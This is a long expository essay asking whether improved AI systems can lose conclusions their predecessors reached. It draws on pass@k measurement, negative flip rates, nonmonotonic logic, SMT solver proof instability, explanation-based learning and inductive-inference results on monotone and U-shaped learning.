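# Can better reasoning lose conclusions? The monotonicity assumption in arguments about growing AI capability

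## The claim that better reasoning never loses a conclusion

The monotonicity assumption is the claim that every improved version of a system can still reach every conclusion the original could. Many arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on this assumption, but writers seldom state it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes continual updating of released models as a way for capabilities to "accumulate across successive training rounds". *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) says current practice makes an "implicit bet" that each training step adds abilities without sacrificing broad knowledge.

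The assumption matters most in threshold-crossing arguments. In its simplest form, such an argument has two premises: once capability passes a certain level, a system can work out some particular thing, such as how to tell a test from real use, and capability will pass that level and keep rising. The conclusion is that every system from then on will be able to work it out. Without the assumption, the premises don't support "from then on", because a more capable system might fail to work out something a less capable one could.

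In symbols, let S be a system, and hold fixed both the information it receives and the budget of time or attempts it may spend. D(S) is the set of conclusions that S can reach under those conditions, its derivable conclusions. The monotonicity assumption is then

D(S) ⊆ D(S′) whenever S′ improves on S,

where ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand one. A single conclusion that belongs to D(S) and not to D(S′) is enough to refute it. The claim that D(S′) is merely larger than D(S) is much weaker, since it allows any number of losses so long as the gains outnumber them.

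In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) states nearly the same condition and calls it "capability preservation". Under this condition, if one system in a series can validly solve a task, the same model and the same valid chain of reasoning remain available in the next. Majumdar concludes that each system's set of solved tasks contains the previous system's set, and derives a law of diminishing returns. Let U(n) be the probability that the nth system solves a task drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Because the sets are nested, U(n) never falls. It also cannot exceed 1, so it approaches a limit and the increases between successive systems shrink to zero. Since no system loses a task, each increase equals the probability of the newly solved tasks, so that probability also shrinks to zero.

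The last step depends entirely on the assumption. Without it, a series of systems could alternate forever between solving one half of all tasks and solving the other half. U(n) would stay at one half, even though each new system would solve every task its predecessor failed. The derivation of the nested sets also has a gap, because the assumption only keeps a chain of reasoning *available*, while Majumdar counts a task as solved only if the system *produces* a valid solution.

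### What counts as an improvement

"Better" can mean at least three different changes. One is adding premises, which are facts to reason from. In classical logic, extra premises never remove a theorem, and the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a "monotonic" logic by that property in its section *Non-monotonic Reasoning*. Everyday reasoning often lacks this property, because people draw conclusions by default and withdraw them when they learn of an exception. Since D(S) holds the incoming information fixed, new premises count as an improvement to the system only when they become part of it, for instance as facts in its memory.

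A system can also gain inference rules or running time, which let it take new kinds of step, or more steps, from the same starting facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an idealised reasoner of this sort. A slow deductive process supplies it with theorems day by day, and it assigns a probability to every sentence of its formal language. With more time, the list of theorems only grows, but the reasoner keeps revising its probabilities. Before it has calculated some remote digit of π, it should give about a 10% probability to the digit being a 7. Calculating the digit then moves that probability towards 0% or 100%.

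Retraining is different, and explaining it requires describing how developers make a language model. The model is a neural network, a very large web of connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Over weeks or months of pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The result is called a base model, though researchers also use that term more loosely for the model before whichever training step they are studying.

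Developers then train the model further to prepare it for use. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, for instance, a general model that developers train further on radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, and training rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others. When a program can check the attempts, as with many mathematics and coding problems, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It makes correct attempts more likely.

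All of these steps adjust weights that the model's other abilities also depend on. Training does not simply add conclusions to a stored list, so neither logic nor the definition of training guarantees that D(S) ⊆ D(S′). Developers could enforce the relation by checking it. *POWERPLAY* (2011), a design for a problem solver that invents its own tasks, requires a demonstration after each change that no earlier task has become unsolvable. These demonstrations take time, so the design favours changes that affect few earlier tasks. Standard RLVR, by contrast, keeps no explicit record of which problems the model had already mastered, according to *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

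### Sampling an answer, and what pass@k measures

A language model computes probabilities for words, and software usually chooses the words by a weighted random draw, which is called sampling. The same model can therefore answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so its ability on a given problem is a probability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the range with three programming problems. OpenAI's Codex had a 0.9 chance of solving one of them in a single attempt, a 0.17 chance on another, and a 0.005 chance on the hardest.

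Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. For the hardest of the three Codex problems, that chance is 0.5% with one attempt and about 39% with a hundred. Across all 164 test problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

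To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues drew n samples for each problem, 200 in their case, and counted the number c that were correct. They then averaged

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include no correct one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimate relies on independent samples and on an n that is reasonably large compared with k.

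Which of two models is better can depend on k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a toy case with three problems. The first model's single-attempt success rates are 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second's are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt per problem, the first model leads 53% to 13%. With twenty, the formula above puts the second ahead, 84% to 67%, because the first still almost never solves the problem on which its rate is 0.001.

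Suppose the second set describes an old model and the first set its replacement. With a budget of one attempt, neither model is likely to solve the problem on which the rate fell from 0.05 to 0.001, so the drop makes little difference. With a hundred attempts, the old model almost certainly solves it, while the new one does so about one time in ten. D(S) therefore has a definite membership only for a stated budget.

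The claim also needs a rule for how reliable a success must be. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so a fall from 16 correct attempts out of 16 to 12 out of 16 doesn't count as a loss. Qin and colleagues call a problem mastered only if every sampled attempt is correct, so they count the same fall as partial regression.

### What it takes to conclude something

"Can conclude" is as ambiguous as "better". It may mean that a derivation exists, that the system finds one within its budget, or that the system endorses the result as its answer. A derivation exists for the factors of every thousand-digit number, but a system with an hour to compute may fail to find them. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper that orders capabilities by set inclusion, makes the related point that one system can dominate another in principle and still do worse at a finite budget.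 D(S) has the budget built in, so it is a set of conclusions that the system finds within that budget.

The gap between finding a correct answer and endorsing it can be large. Chen and colleagues observe that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests pick the best of k samples. Their further fine-tuned model, Codex-S, produced at least one correct program within a hundred samples for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead picked the sample to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability, that sample was correct for 44.5% of the problems. For about a third of the problems, the hundred samples included a correct program but the selection rule returned a wrong one.

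Good reasoning accounts for some of that distance. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) argued in *Logic and Reasoning* that people wrongly identify reasoning with proof. Proof only adds lines, whereas reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs, which involves "subtracting as well as adding." Someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, need not go on to believe q. If q is absurd, it may be sensible to give up p instead. Harman adds that a finite mind should not fill its memory with trivial consequences of what it already believes. A better reasoner may therefore see every derivation that a worse one sees but endorse fewer of the conclusions.

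That is a decline only if the dropped conclusion was true, since dropping a false one is a correction. Other authors call the loss of a true conclusion a "negative flip", "forgetting" or "shrinkage". *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) similarly requires that any measure of forgetting not count a justified change of belief as lost information. The monotonicity assumption is worth testing only for correct conclusions, because if it covered everything a system endorses, it would fail as soon as the system corrected one mistake, and nobody would take that as a sign of weaker reasoning.

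Even so, a system can lose a correct conclusion while its reasoning improves. It may hold a true belief because of a bad argument, notice the flaw, and drop the belief before finding a good argument. Such a loss is still a problem for a threshold-crossing argument, because the argument predicts what later systems will conclude, whatever their grounds.

### Why a higher score does not settle the question

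Suppose that an old model solves 70 of 100 problems and its replacement solves 80. The replacement is better by any ordinary standard. Matching the two sets of answers problem by problem might nonetheless give this:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 64 kept | 6 lost | 70 |
| Old model wrong | 16 gained | 14 never solved | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

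The score rose by ten because there were 16 gains and 6 losses. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the change in accuracy as 100(G − L)/N percentage points, where G is the number of gains, L the number of losses and N the number of problems. The two scores therefore fix only the difference between G and L. On 100 problems, scores of 70 and 80 could come from 10 gains and no losses, or from 30 gains and 20 losses. Unless the new model has a perfect score, showing that it lost nothing requires comparing the two models' answers problem by problem.

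Published loss rates use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate for model upgrades as the losses divided by all the problems, which here gives 6 out of 100, or 6%. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* divides the losses by the problems that the old model got right, which gives 6 out of 70, or 8.6%. Qin and colleagues define a retention rate on mastered problems. If one correct answer were enough for mastery, that rate would be 64 out of 70, or 91.4%.

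Gains elsewhere do not make up for a particular loss. As Harmon and colleagues put it, knowing one US president does not compensate for forgetting another. This applies fully to threshold-crossing arguments, which usually concern one specific conclusion, because an average over a hundred problems gives almost no information about any one of them.

An apparent loss can also be due to chance. Harmon and colleagues point out that two models guessing independently on two-option questions will show a loss on 25% of them, although neither model knew any of the answers. They subtract the losses that guessing alone would produce. If the hundred problems in the table were four-option questions, their formula would give about two such losses, leaving four of the six to explain. Random sampling has a similar effect on open-ended problems. If an unchanged model attempts a hundred problems twice, with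 a 0.9 probability of solving each one on each attempt, on average it will get nine right the first time and wrong the second.

Repeated samples reduce this noise, but they cannot show whether the model still has the knowledge behind a lost answer. Harmon and colleagues caution that the test may have failed to elicit that knowledge, since a model that has become worse at following instructions can bury or garble an answer it would give to a different prompt. Such a test establishes only that the new model no longer finds or endorses the conclusion under that prompt and budget.

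## What logic guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

In classical logic, adding premises or rules of inference never makes a provable sentence unprovable. This theorem is much like the monotonicity assumption, but it only covers which proofs exist. A reasoner can still lose conclusions as it learns more if it draws them by default, meets a contradiction or has limited time to search.

### The weakening rule

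Write Γ ⊢ φ for "the sentence φ is provable from the premises Γ". The weakening rule is

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ, ψ ⊢ φ,

where ψ is any further premise. It holds because of what a proof is: a finite list of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Adding ψ to the premises leaves every line as legitimate as before, so the same list still proves φ. Adding a rule of inference changes nothing either, since the old proof simply doesn't use it. Even an invalid rule removes no theorem, although it may add false ones.

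Another argument starts from meaning. In *Nonmonotonic Logics and Semantics*, Lehmann credits the logician Alfred Tarski with the definition that a sentence follows from some premises if it is true in every model of them. A model is, roughly, a possible situation in which all the premises are true. Adding premises can only rule out situations, so a sentence true in all the original situations is true in all that remain.

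Monotonicity is therefore part of what certain proof means. Suppose S′ has all the premises and rules of S, and both have unlimited time and search systematically enough to find every proof eventually. Then D(S) ⊆ D(S′).

### Conclusions drawn by default

People seldom have premises that settle a question. If told that Tweety is a bird, most would conclude that Tweety flies. A programmer can express this with a rule that something flies if it is a bird and is not abnormal with respect to flying. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes rules of this kind. The system assumes that a bird is not abnormal unless it can derive that the bird is abnormal.

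Given only that Tweety is a bird, the system finds no sign of abnormality and concludes that Tweety flies. If we add the premises that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are abnormal with respect to flying, the system derives that Tweety is abnormal. The rule then no longer applies, and the system loses the conclusion even though it has kept every earlier premise and rule.

A default conclusion can also disappear and come back. In the textbook's example, an agent learns that a holiday resort is on a beach and infers that guests can swim there. When it learns that the beach is in an enclosed bay near a big city, it can no longer infer this. When it learns that the resort is in British Columbia, where the programmer has made an exception for such beaches, it can again infer that guests can swim. The agent knows more at each stage, so a threshold-crossing argument about this conclusion would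 fail.

Let C(A) be the set of conclusions that a reasoner draws from the premises A. Its reasoning is nonmonotonic if, for some A ⊆ B, C(A) contains a conclusion that C(B) lacks. Lehmann explains such reasoning by changing Tarski's definition so that a conclusion has to be true only in the preferred models of the premises, which are roughly the most normal situations where the premises hold. Tweety flies in the most normal situations where Tweety is a bird. Adding the premise that Tweety is a penguin rules out all of those situations, and Tweety doesn't fly in the most normal ones that remain.

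Many default systems keep a weaker guarantee, cautious monotonicity:

if A ⊆ B ⊆ C(A), then C(A) ⊆ C(B).

Here B consists of A plus some things the reasoner had already concluded from A. Adding these as premises removes no conclusions. If the reasoner has concluded that Tweety flies and has feathers, then confirming that Tweety has feathers cannot remove the conclusion that it flies. According to Lehmann, researchers in the field all seem to accept this requirement as reasonable.

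The proof is short when there are finitely many situations and some ordering ranks them by normality. The added premises are conclusions already drawn, so they are true in all the most normal situations and rule none of them out. Every less normal situation that remains still has one of the most normal situations ranked above it. The most normal situations are therefore the same as before, and so are the conclusions. Freund and Lehmann, in *Nonmonotonic inference operations*, call inference "cumulative" when adding its conclusions as premises leaves the conclusions unchanged.

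Cautious monotonicity guarantees that a reasoner keeps its conclusions when it stores its own results, but not when it learns something new, such as the fact that Tweety is a penguin. *Restricted Monotonicity* (Lifschitz, 1993) describes a guarantee that covers some new information. Certain assumptions only narrow the set of domains a system might be describing, so more conclusions should be true of every domain that remains. Lifschitz argues that designers should verify that their default systems behave this way when they add such assumptions.

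### Contradictory premises

A reasoner could try to protect its default conclusions by turning them all into fixed premises. Under Lehmann's requirement of "threshold monotonicity", adding more premises after that removes no conclusions, so the reasoner keeps "Tweety flies" whatever it learns. But if its premises also include "no penguin flies", learning that Tweety is a penguin produces a contradiction.

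In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction:

1. Tweety flies. (premise)
2. Tweety does not fly. (from "Tweety is a penguin" and "no penguin flies")
3. Tweety flies or 7 is even. (from 1)
4. 7 is even. (from 3, since 2 rules out the other alternative)

Any sentence could replace "7 is even", so Freund and Lehmann define an inconsistent set of premises as one from which every sentence follows. The weakening rule still holds, since no theorem has disappeared, but it is useless because the negation of every theorem is now a theorem too. Paraconsistent logics block the derivation, usually by rejecting the step from line 3 to line 4, which also rules out legitimate arguments that use that step.

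The sentences "Tweety is a penguin", "no penguin flies" and "Tweety flies" cannot all be true. A classical reasoner who accepts all three must drop one to keep drawing useful conclusions. Dropping any one restores consistency, and the rules of logic do not determine which one to drop.

This choice can lead the reasoner to drop a true conclusion. Suppose Tweety is a sparrow, but a usually reliable zookeeper mistakenly reports that it is a penguin. A reasoner that trusts the zookeeper will give up the true belief that Tweety flies, which may be sensible given its evidence. Learners that revise their hypotheses as data arrive face such choices repeatedly.

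### More rules, the same time to search

A reasoner can lose conclusions even when its premises are consistent and every conclusion is certain, because it has to find a proof before it can use it. Suppose a prover searches blindly for a proof ten steps long, with three possible moves at each step. It has 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, sequences to try. A new lemma that adds a fourth move at each step raises the number to about 1,050,000. If the prover has time for only 100,000 sequences, it is certain to find the proof without the lemma but probably won't find it with the lemma. If the lemma also shortens the proof to eight steps, the number falls to about 66,000 and the prover is again certain to find it. A new lemma can therefore make some theorems easier to prove and others harder.

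Researchers met this trade-off in the 1980s while working on explanation-based learning, in which a problem solver works out why a choice succeeded or failed and generalises the explanation into a rule for later searches. The PRODIGY system learned "control rules" that steered it towards promising steps and away from dead ends, but repeatedly testing whether the rules applied took time. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states that the cumulative benefits of applying the learned knowledge must outweigh the cumulative effort of testing whether it applies. *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988) warns that this knowledge may not be useful in practice, and describes a version of PRODIGY that estimates the benefits of what it learns and the effort of using it.

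Researchers call this the utility problem. Suppose a rule saves 200 steps whenever it applies, but applies in only one test out of a hundred. It saves two steps per test on average. If each test takes three steps, learning the rule has made the system slower, even though the rule is correct. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes two sources of the slowdown: individual rules that take a very long time to test, and the accumulated time added by learning many rules. Under a fixed time limit, either can stop the system from solving a problem it could solve before.

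One remedy is to keep only the rules that save more time than they add. *COMPOSER*, a later system, used statistical methods to weigh that trade-off. Selecting rules this way should raise the number of problems solved, but a rule that saves time on average can still slow the search on a particular problem past its limit, so there is no guarantee that every problem solved before will still be solved.

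### Small changes that break automated proofs

Researchers in automated program verification have measured how often provers fail on theorems they could previously prove. A developer writes a program and a specification of what it should do. A tool such as Dafny or F⋆ translates the claim that the program meets its specification into a logical query, which an SMT solver tries to prove. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", roughly logic combined with subjects such as arithmetic.) No algorithm can settle every such query, so solvers use rules of thumb to decide what to try next. Developers complain of "proof instability", in which a trivial change, such as renaming a variable, stops a solver from proving something it could prove before.

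Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured this instability on 17,043 queries from six verification projects. They shuffled each query's statements or renamed its symbols, which does not affect its meaning, and also changed the seed for the solver's random choices. For each type of change, they ran 60 variants of each query, with a limit of 60 seconds per variant. They classed a query as stable if the solver proved at least 95% of the variants, unsolvable if it proved fewer than 5%, and unstable in between, using statistical tests to allow for sampling error. The latest version of the Z3 solver was unstable on 2.6% of the queries overall and 5.0% in the worst project.

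Zhou and colleagues also compared eight versions of Z3, released between 2015 and 2023. Between the 2019 version 4.8.5 and the 2020 version 4.8.8, 285 queries went from stable to unstable, which is 1.7% of the total. Z3's developers made 1,453 code changes in that period, but Zhou and colleagues traced 192 of the 285 cases to two of them. Neither change added more than 18 lines, and both affected how Z3 orders the alternatives in an "or" statement. The developers independently identified the same two changes and merged a fix.

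An unstable query is only a partial loss, because the solver still proves some of its variants. The projects' developers had also revised their programs until an older solver accepted them, so the queries favour older versions. Three of the six projects became notably less stable with newer versions, while two stayed almost entirely stable throughout. Raising the time limit to 150 seconds on two of the projects reduced the number of unsolvable queries but left the unstable share about the same.

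In a follow-up study, *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of extra premises directly. Queries often contained thousands of background statements, of which a successful proof typically used less than 4%. When the researchers removed the statements the proof had not used, 78% of 545 unstable queries became stable, and 99.5% of the stable ones stayed stable. The weakening rule guarantees that the surplus statements could not make any theorem unprovable, yet they accounted for most of the instability.

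Such precise pruning requires an existing proof, so the researchers also built SHAKE, a tool that estimates a statement's relevance from the symbols it shares with the goal. With an earlier successful proof to show how distantly related the needed statements were, SHAKE stabilised 30% of the unstable queries on Z3 and 41% on another solver, cvc5. Its default mode, which needs no earlier proof, raised the number of queries that cvc5 solved in one project from 259 to 449. On Z3, the same mode reduced the total number solved by 0.45%, so removing premises can also lose theorems.

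Zhou, Shah and colleagues, in *Cazamariposas*, looked for the formulas that make queries unstable. Their tool repaired 70% of 615 unstable queries from 12 projects, and 87% of the repairs involved a single formula. One repair hid the definition of an unrelated function, which came from a different software package. The weakening rule makes such a deletion safe, because anything that follows from the remaining premises also follows from the full set. Other queries needed an added formula, such as a specific instance of a general rule that the solver had failed to apply.

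Other studies found smaller or mixed effects. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports tests on four projects written for Verus, a verification tool whose proofs tend to be more stable than those of similar tools. Giving the solver more background facts made most projects slightly less stable and one more stable. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) proposes rewriting queries into a standard form to remove trivial differences before the solver starts. According to the *Cazamariposas* paper, this method reduced instability by 20% on one set of queries but increased it by 76% on another and by 4% overall.

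Instability appears to be worst near the limit of what a solver can do. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 reordered queries from three areas of software engineering. They counted a query as unstable if its running time varied greatly with the order of its statements, or if the solver finished within the time limit for some orders but not others. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the area, but the share reached 29% among queries on which at least one solver had timed out. Queries that took longer on average also tended to vary more. This matters for threshold-crossing arguments because a conclusion a system has only just become able to reach is also near its limit.

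Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, argue that most instability comes from fixable engineering problems. They examined 11 unstable queries and traced six to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings, and three to mistaken expectations about how Z3 works. One example has only two premises, "A(0) or B(0)" and "for every x, neither A(x) nor B(x)". Setting x to 0 in the second premise contradicts the first, but Z3 makes that substitution only if it treats A(0) as relevant. If it first explores the case where B(0) is true and A(0) is false, it ignores A(0) and returns "unknown". When the researchers randomized Z3's choice of branch, half of the possible outcomes were failures of this kind.

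The 11 queries were not a systematic sample. Cebeci and colleagues concede that some instability may be unavoidable, because solvers must use rules of thumb to be efficient. Even if they are right about most cases, someone must notice and repair each loss, while the monotonicity assumption requires that no loss occur.

### Running the old prover first

A natural reply is that a stronger prover can always run the weaker one first, so it need never lose anything. Let P be the old prover and Q the new one, and let D_T(P) be the set of theorems that P proves within time T. Build a combined prover R that runs P for time T and then, if P has failed, runs Q for time T. Then

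D_T(P) ∪ D_T(Q) ⊆ D_2T(R).

R is guaranteed to keep every theorem that P or Q could prove, but only if the time limit doubles from T to 2T. If the limit stays at T and P and Q get half each, R can lose any theorem for which P needed more than T/2.

Alternating between the two provers wastes less time than running one after the other. Suppose each prover has a 60-second limit, and Q can prove in one second a theorem that P cannot prove. If P runs first, the proof arrives after 61 seconds. If the provers take turns in short steps, it arrives after about two seconds. Taking turns also means that any theorem P can prove alone in time t takes at most about 2t.

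The slowdown grows with repeated upgrades. If ten provers share the time equally, each proof can take ten times as long as it would with its own prover running alone. If each new prover instead gets half the time and the previous combination gets the rest, then after ten upgrades the original prover gets 1/1,024 of the time, and a proof that took one second can take 17 minutes. But if each upgrade also comes with a computer twice as fast, that proof still takes about a second.

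Engineers can also run the provers in parallel, which takes more processors but little extra time. Amazon Web Services does this when it checks its customers' access policies, sending each query to several solvers and using the first answer. Its engineers had planned to replace one solver with a newer version, but the newer version timed out on some queries that the old one could solve within 30 seconds. They ended up running both, so they have to maintain the old solver, patch its bugs and check that its answers are correct.

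This works only if the old prover receives the old query. If it also receives the new premises, its search changes and it may fail. Given only the old premises, and the same random seed if it uses one, it will find the same proof as before, and by the weakening rule that proof is still valid for the enlarged set of premises. Rerunning the old query doesn't help a developer who has changed the program, because the query is then new to both provers.

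The construction also works much better for proofs than for other kinds of conclusion. If one sound prover finds a proof and the other runs out of time, the results don't conflict and the system can accept the proof. But an old default reasoner may conclude that Tweety flies while its replacement concludes that Tweety doesn't. A system that runs both can derive both conclusions, and it still has to choose which one to endorse. If it always prefers the old answer, it keeps every old mistake, and if it always prefers the new one, it can lose correct answers. The same choice arises when a language model changes its answer while reasoning for longer.

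## What learning theory proves about learners that must retract

A default reasoner loses a conclusion when it learns of an exception. A learner that generalises from examples may also lose conclusions, because any rule that goes beyond the examples may be too broad, and narrowing it means giving some up. Learning theorists have worked out which of these retractions a learner can avoid, first for learners that must end up exactly right and later for learners that only need a low average error.

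### Gold's model

E. Mark Gold introduced the standard model in 1967. A learner sees the members of a set of natural numbers one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every member eventually appears. After each number, the learner guesses the whole set by outputting a program that lists its members. *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference* (Kötzing and Palenta, 2014) describes a learner that guesses "all multiples of 4" as long as every number it sees is divisible by 4. When it sees a 6, it might switch to "all multiples of 2".

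The learner succeeds on a set if it eventually settles on one correct program, whatever order the numbers come in. It doesn't have to detect that it has settled. Any single set is trivial to learn, since a learner can output a correct program for that set every time. Researchers therefore ask which *classes* of sets are learnable, meaning that one learner succeeds on every set in the class.

Each guess is a collection of conclusions of the form "this number belongs to the set". Let L be the true set and G(n) the learner's guess after n examples. Doskoč and Kötzing (2020), in *Mapping Monotonic Restrictions in Inductive Inference*, define two restrictions that date from 1991. A learner is strongly monotone if it never drops a number it has guessed:

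G(m) ⊆ G(n) whenever m ≤ n.

It is monotone if it never drops a *correct* number:

G(m) ∩ L ⊆ G(n) ∩ L whenever m ≤ n,

where ∩ picks out the members that two sets share. Monotone learning is therefore the monotonicity assumption applied to true conclusions about membership, with more examples as the improvement. Strongly monotone learning forbids corrections as well as losses. Theorists have also studied the mirror image of monotone learning, in which a learner never readmits a number it has correctly excluded. According to Doskoč and Kötzing, each of these two restrictions allows some classes that the other rules out.

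### A class that forces retractions

Suppose a class contains the set of all even numbers, E = {0, 2, 4, …}, and, for every k, the finite set F(k) = {0, 2, …, 2k, 2k+1}. F(3), for example, is {0, 2, 4, 6, 7}. A simple learner can identify any set in this class. It guesses E as long as it has seen only even numbers. When it sees an odd number 2k+1, it switches to F(k), the only set in the class that contains that number, and never changes its guess again.

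No strongly monotone learner can master the class. Suppose we show a successful learner 0, 2, 4 and so on. The true set may be E, so the learner must guess E after finitely many numbers, say after 0, 2, 4 and 6. These four numbers also belong to F(3), so the true set may be F(3) instead. If we now show the learner 7 and keep repeating members of F(3), it must eventually guess F(3), which means dropping 8, 10, 12 and every larger even number. The same argument applies wherever the learner first guesses E, because some F(k) contains everything it has seen. A learner that guesses only the numbers it has seen avoids guessing too much, but it never guesses the infinite set E.

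The simple learner is nevertheless monotone, because it retracts only errors. It drops only the even numbers above 2k, none of which belongs to F(k), and it does so only when it switches from E to F(k).

The learner can retract safely only because it knows which sets are possible. No set in the class contains both 7 and 8, so once it has seen 7, it can safely drop 8. Doskoč and Kötzing prove that a learner that must be monotone (never lose a true conclusion) on every sequence of numbers, including those from sets it cannot learn, must also be strongly monotone (never retract anything). This is because if the learner ever drops 8, the next number could be 8, and it would then have dropped a true member.

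### A class that forces losses

Some classes force even the best learner to drop a true member from its guess. Kötzing and Palenta keep E but replace the finite sets with H(k) = {0, 1, 2, …, 2k+1}. A learner can succeed on this class by guessing E until it sees an odd number, then guessing all the numbers up to the largest odd number it has seen.

No monotone learner can do it. Suppose we show a successful learner 0, 2, 4 and so on until it guesses E, and that this happens after 4. Everything it has seen belongs to H(2) = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, so we can show it members of H(2) until it guesses that set and drops 6. Everything it has seen also belongs to H(3) = {0, 1, …, 7}, so we can then show it members of H(3) until it guesses H(3). If H(3) is the true set, the learner correctly included 6, dropped it and then included it again.

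Monotone learners are thus weaker than unrestricted ones. At the middle stage, the learner has seen more examples than at the start and its guess fits all of them, but it has lost a true conclusion. A threshold-crossing argument about "6 belongs to the set" would fail at that stage. Kötzing and Palenta note that even requiring a learner to keep any guess that fits all the data so far reduces the range of classes it can learn.

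### Giving up a correct hypothesis

In that example, the learner's first two hypotheses are both wrong as a whole, although they contain many true conclusions. A learner can also give up a hypothesis that is entirely correct. In *Theory of U-Shaped Learning*, Case begins with a child who says "spoke", later says "speaked", and finally returns to "spoke". Psychologists call this U-shaped learning because performance falls and then recovers. They had mostly tried to explain how it happens, while Case asked whether some tasks are impossible to learn without it.

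Whether a learner must sometimes give up a correct hypothesis and later return to it, a pattern called a U-shape, depends on what counts as success. Gold's original criterion, explanatory learning, requires the learner to settle on one correct program. Behaviourally correct learning requires only that all its guesses be correct from some point on, so it may keep switching between different programs that list the same set. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs list the same set, and the looser criterion makes more classes learnable. Carlucci and Case report in *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning* that any class learnable in the explanatory sense can be learned without U-shapes. Under behaviourally correct learning, some classes are learnable only with them.

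Kötzing and Palenta describe "poisoning", a technique that Case and Kötzing used to remove U-shapes from explanatory learners. It alters each guess so that the guess is correct only if it is final. While the guessed program lists its members, it also checks whether the original learner would change its guess on seeing them. If so, the program spoils the rest of its list, which makes the guess wrong. Theorists can first adjust any successful explanatory learner so that its final guess passes the check. The new learner may abandon many guesses, but never a correct one. Poisoning doesn't work for behaviourally correct learners, because they may go on changing programs forever while all of them are correct, and the check would spoil those correct guesses too.

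Carlucci and Case also sketch how to force a U-shape. The construction starts with a finite set A whose members lead the learner to guess a larger set B. If the class contains both sets, the true set could still be A. The learner sees the members of A repeated until it guesses A, and then sees the rest of B until it returns to B. If B is the true set, the learner has gone from a correct hypothesis to a wrong one and back. The harder part of the proof is constructing a single class that some learner can learn, but only with U-shapes.

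Vacillatory learning lies between the two criteria, and its learners may end up switching between at most b correct programs. Each increase in b makes more classes learnable, but Carlucci and Case show that forbidding U-shapes removes the entire advantage. Suppose a vacillatory learner has no U-shapes. A second learner can simulate it, copying each program the first time it appears and ignoring repeats. Once the first learner has made a correct guess, all its later guesses are correct, and only finitely many of them are new. The second learner therefore settles on one correct program. This means explanatory learners can learn every class that vacillatory learners can learn without U-shapes, so the additional classes all require U-shapes.

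The classes in these proofs are artificial. In one of them, for b = 2, at least one of the two smallest members of each set encodes a program that lists the set, and no other member does. Case has argued that when a self-referential example shows that something is possible, natural examples exist too. He and Carlucci compare this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for which mathematicians found natural examples only decades later. But they call finding a natural class that requires U-shapes a difficult challenge.

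The theorems also do not establish that children need U-shapes. Researchers can observe what a child says but not which grammar the child is using. Carlucci and Case also make their suggestion only on the condition that language learning resembles vacillatory learning of such classes.

Extra memory doesn't always remove the need for U-shapes. Carlucci and Case describe learners that see only the current example and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. With three states, such a learner can learn some classes that no learner of this kind can learn without U-shapes, with any finite number of states. Yet learners that see only the current example and remember only their latest guess never need U-shapes.

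Every successful learner in these models eventually reaches a point after which all its guesses are correct. But where U-shapes are necessary, an observer who sees a correct hypothesis cannot infer that the learner has passed that point, and a threshold-crossing argument depends on that inference.

### When more data raises the expected error

Gold's learners receive only true members of the set and must end up exactly right. In statistical learning theory, the examples are a random sample, possibly with noisy labels, and the learner's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. A learning curve shows how this error, averaged over possible training samples, changes with the number of examples.

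The curve can rise even for a very simple method. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new point the label of the closest training example. Suppose that 10% of all points lie at the centre of an equilateral triangle and have label 1, while 30% lie at each corner and have label 0. With one training example, the rule gives every point that example's label. The example comes from a corner 90% of the time, for an error of 10%, and from the centre 10% of the time, for an error of 90%, so the expected error is 18%.

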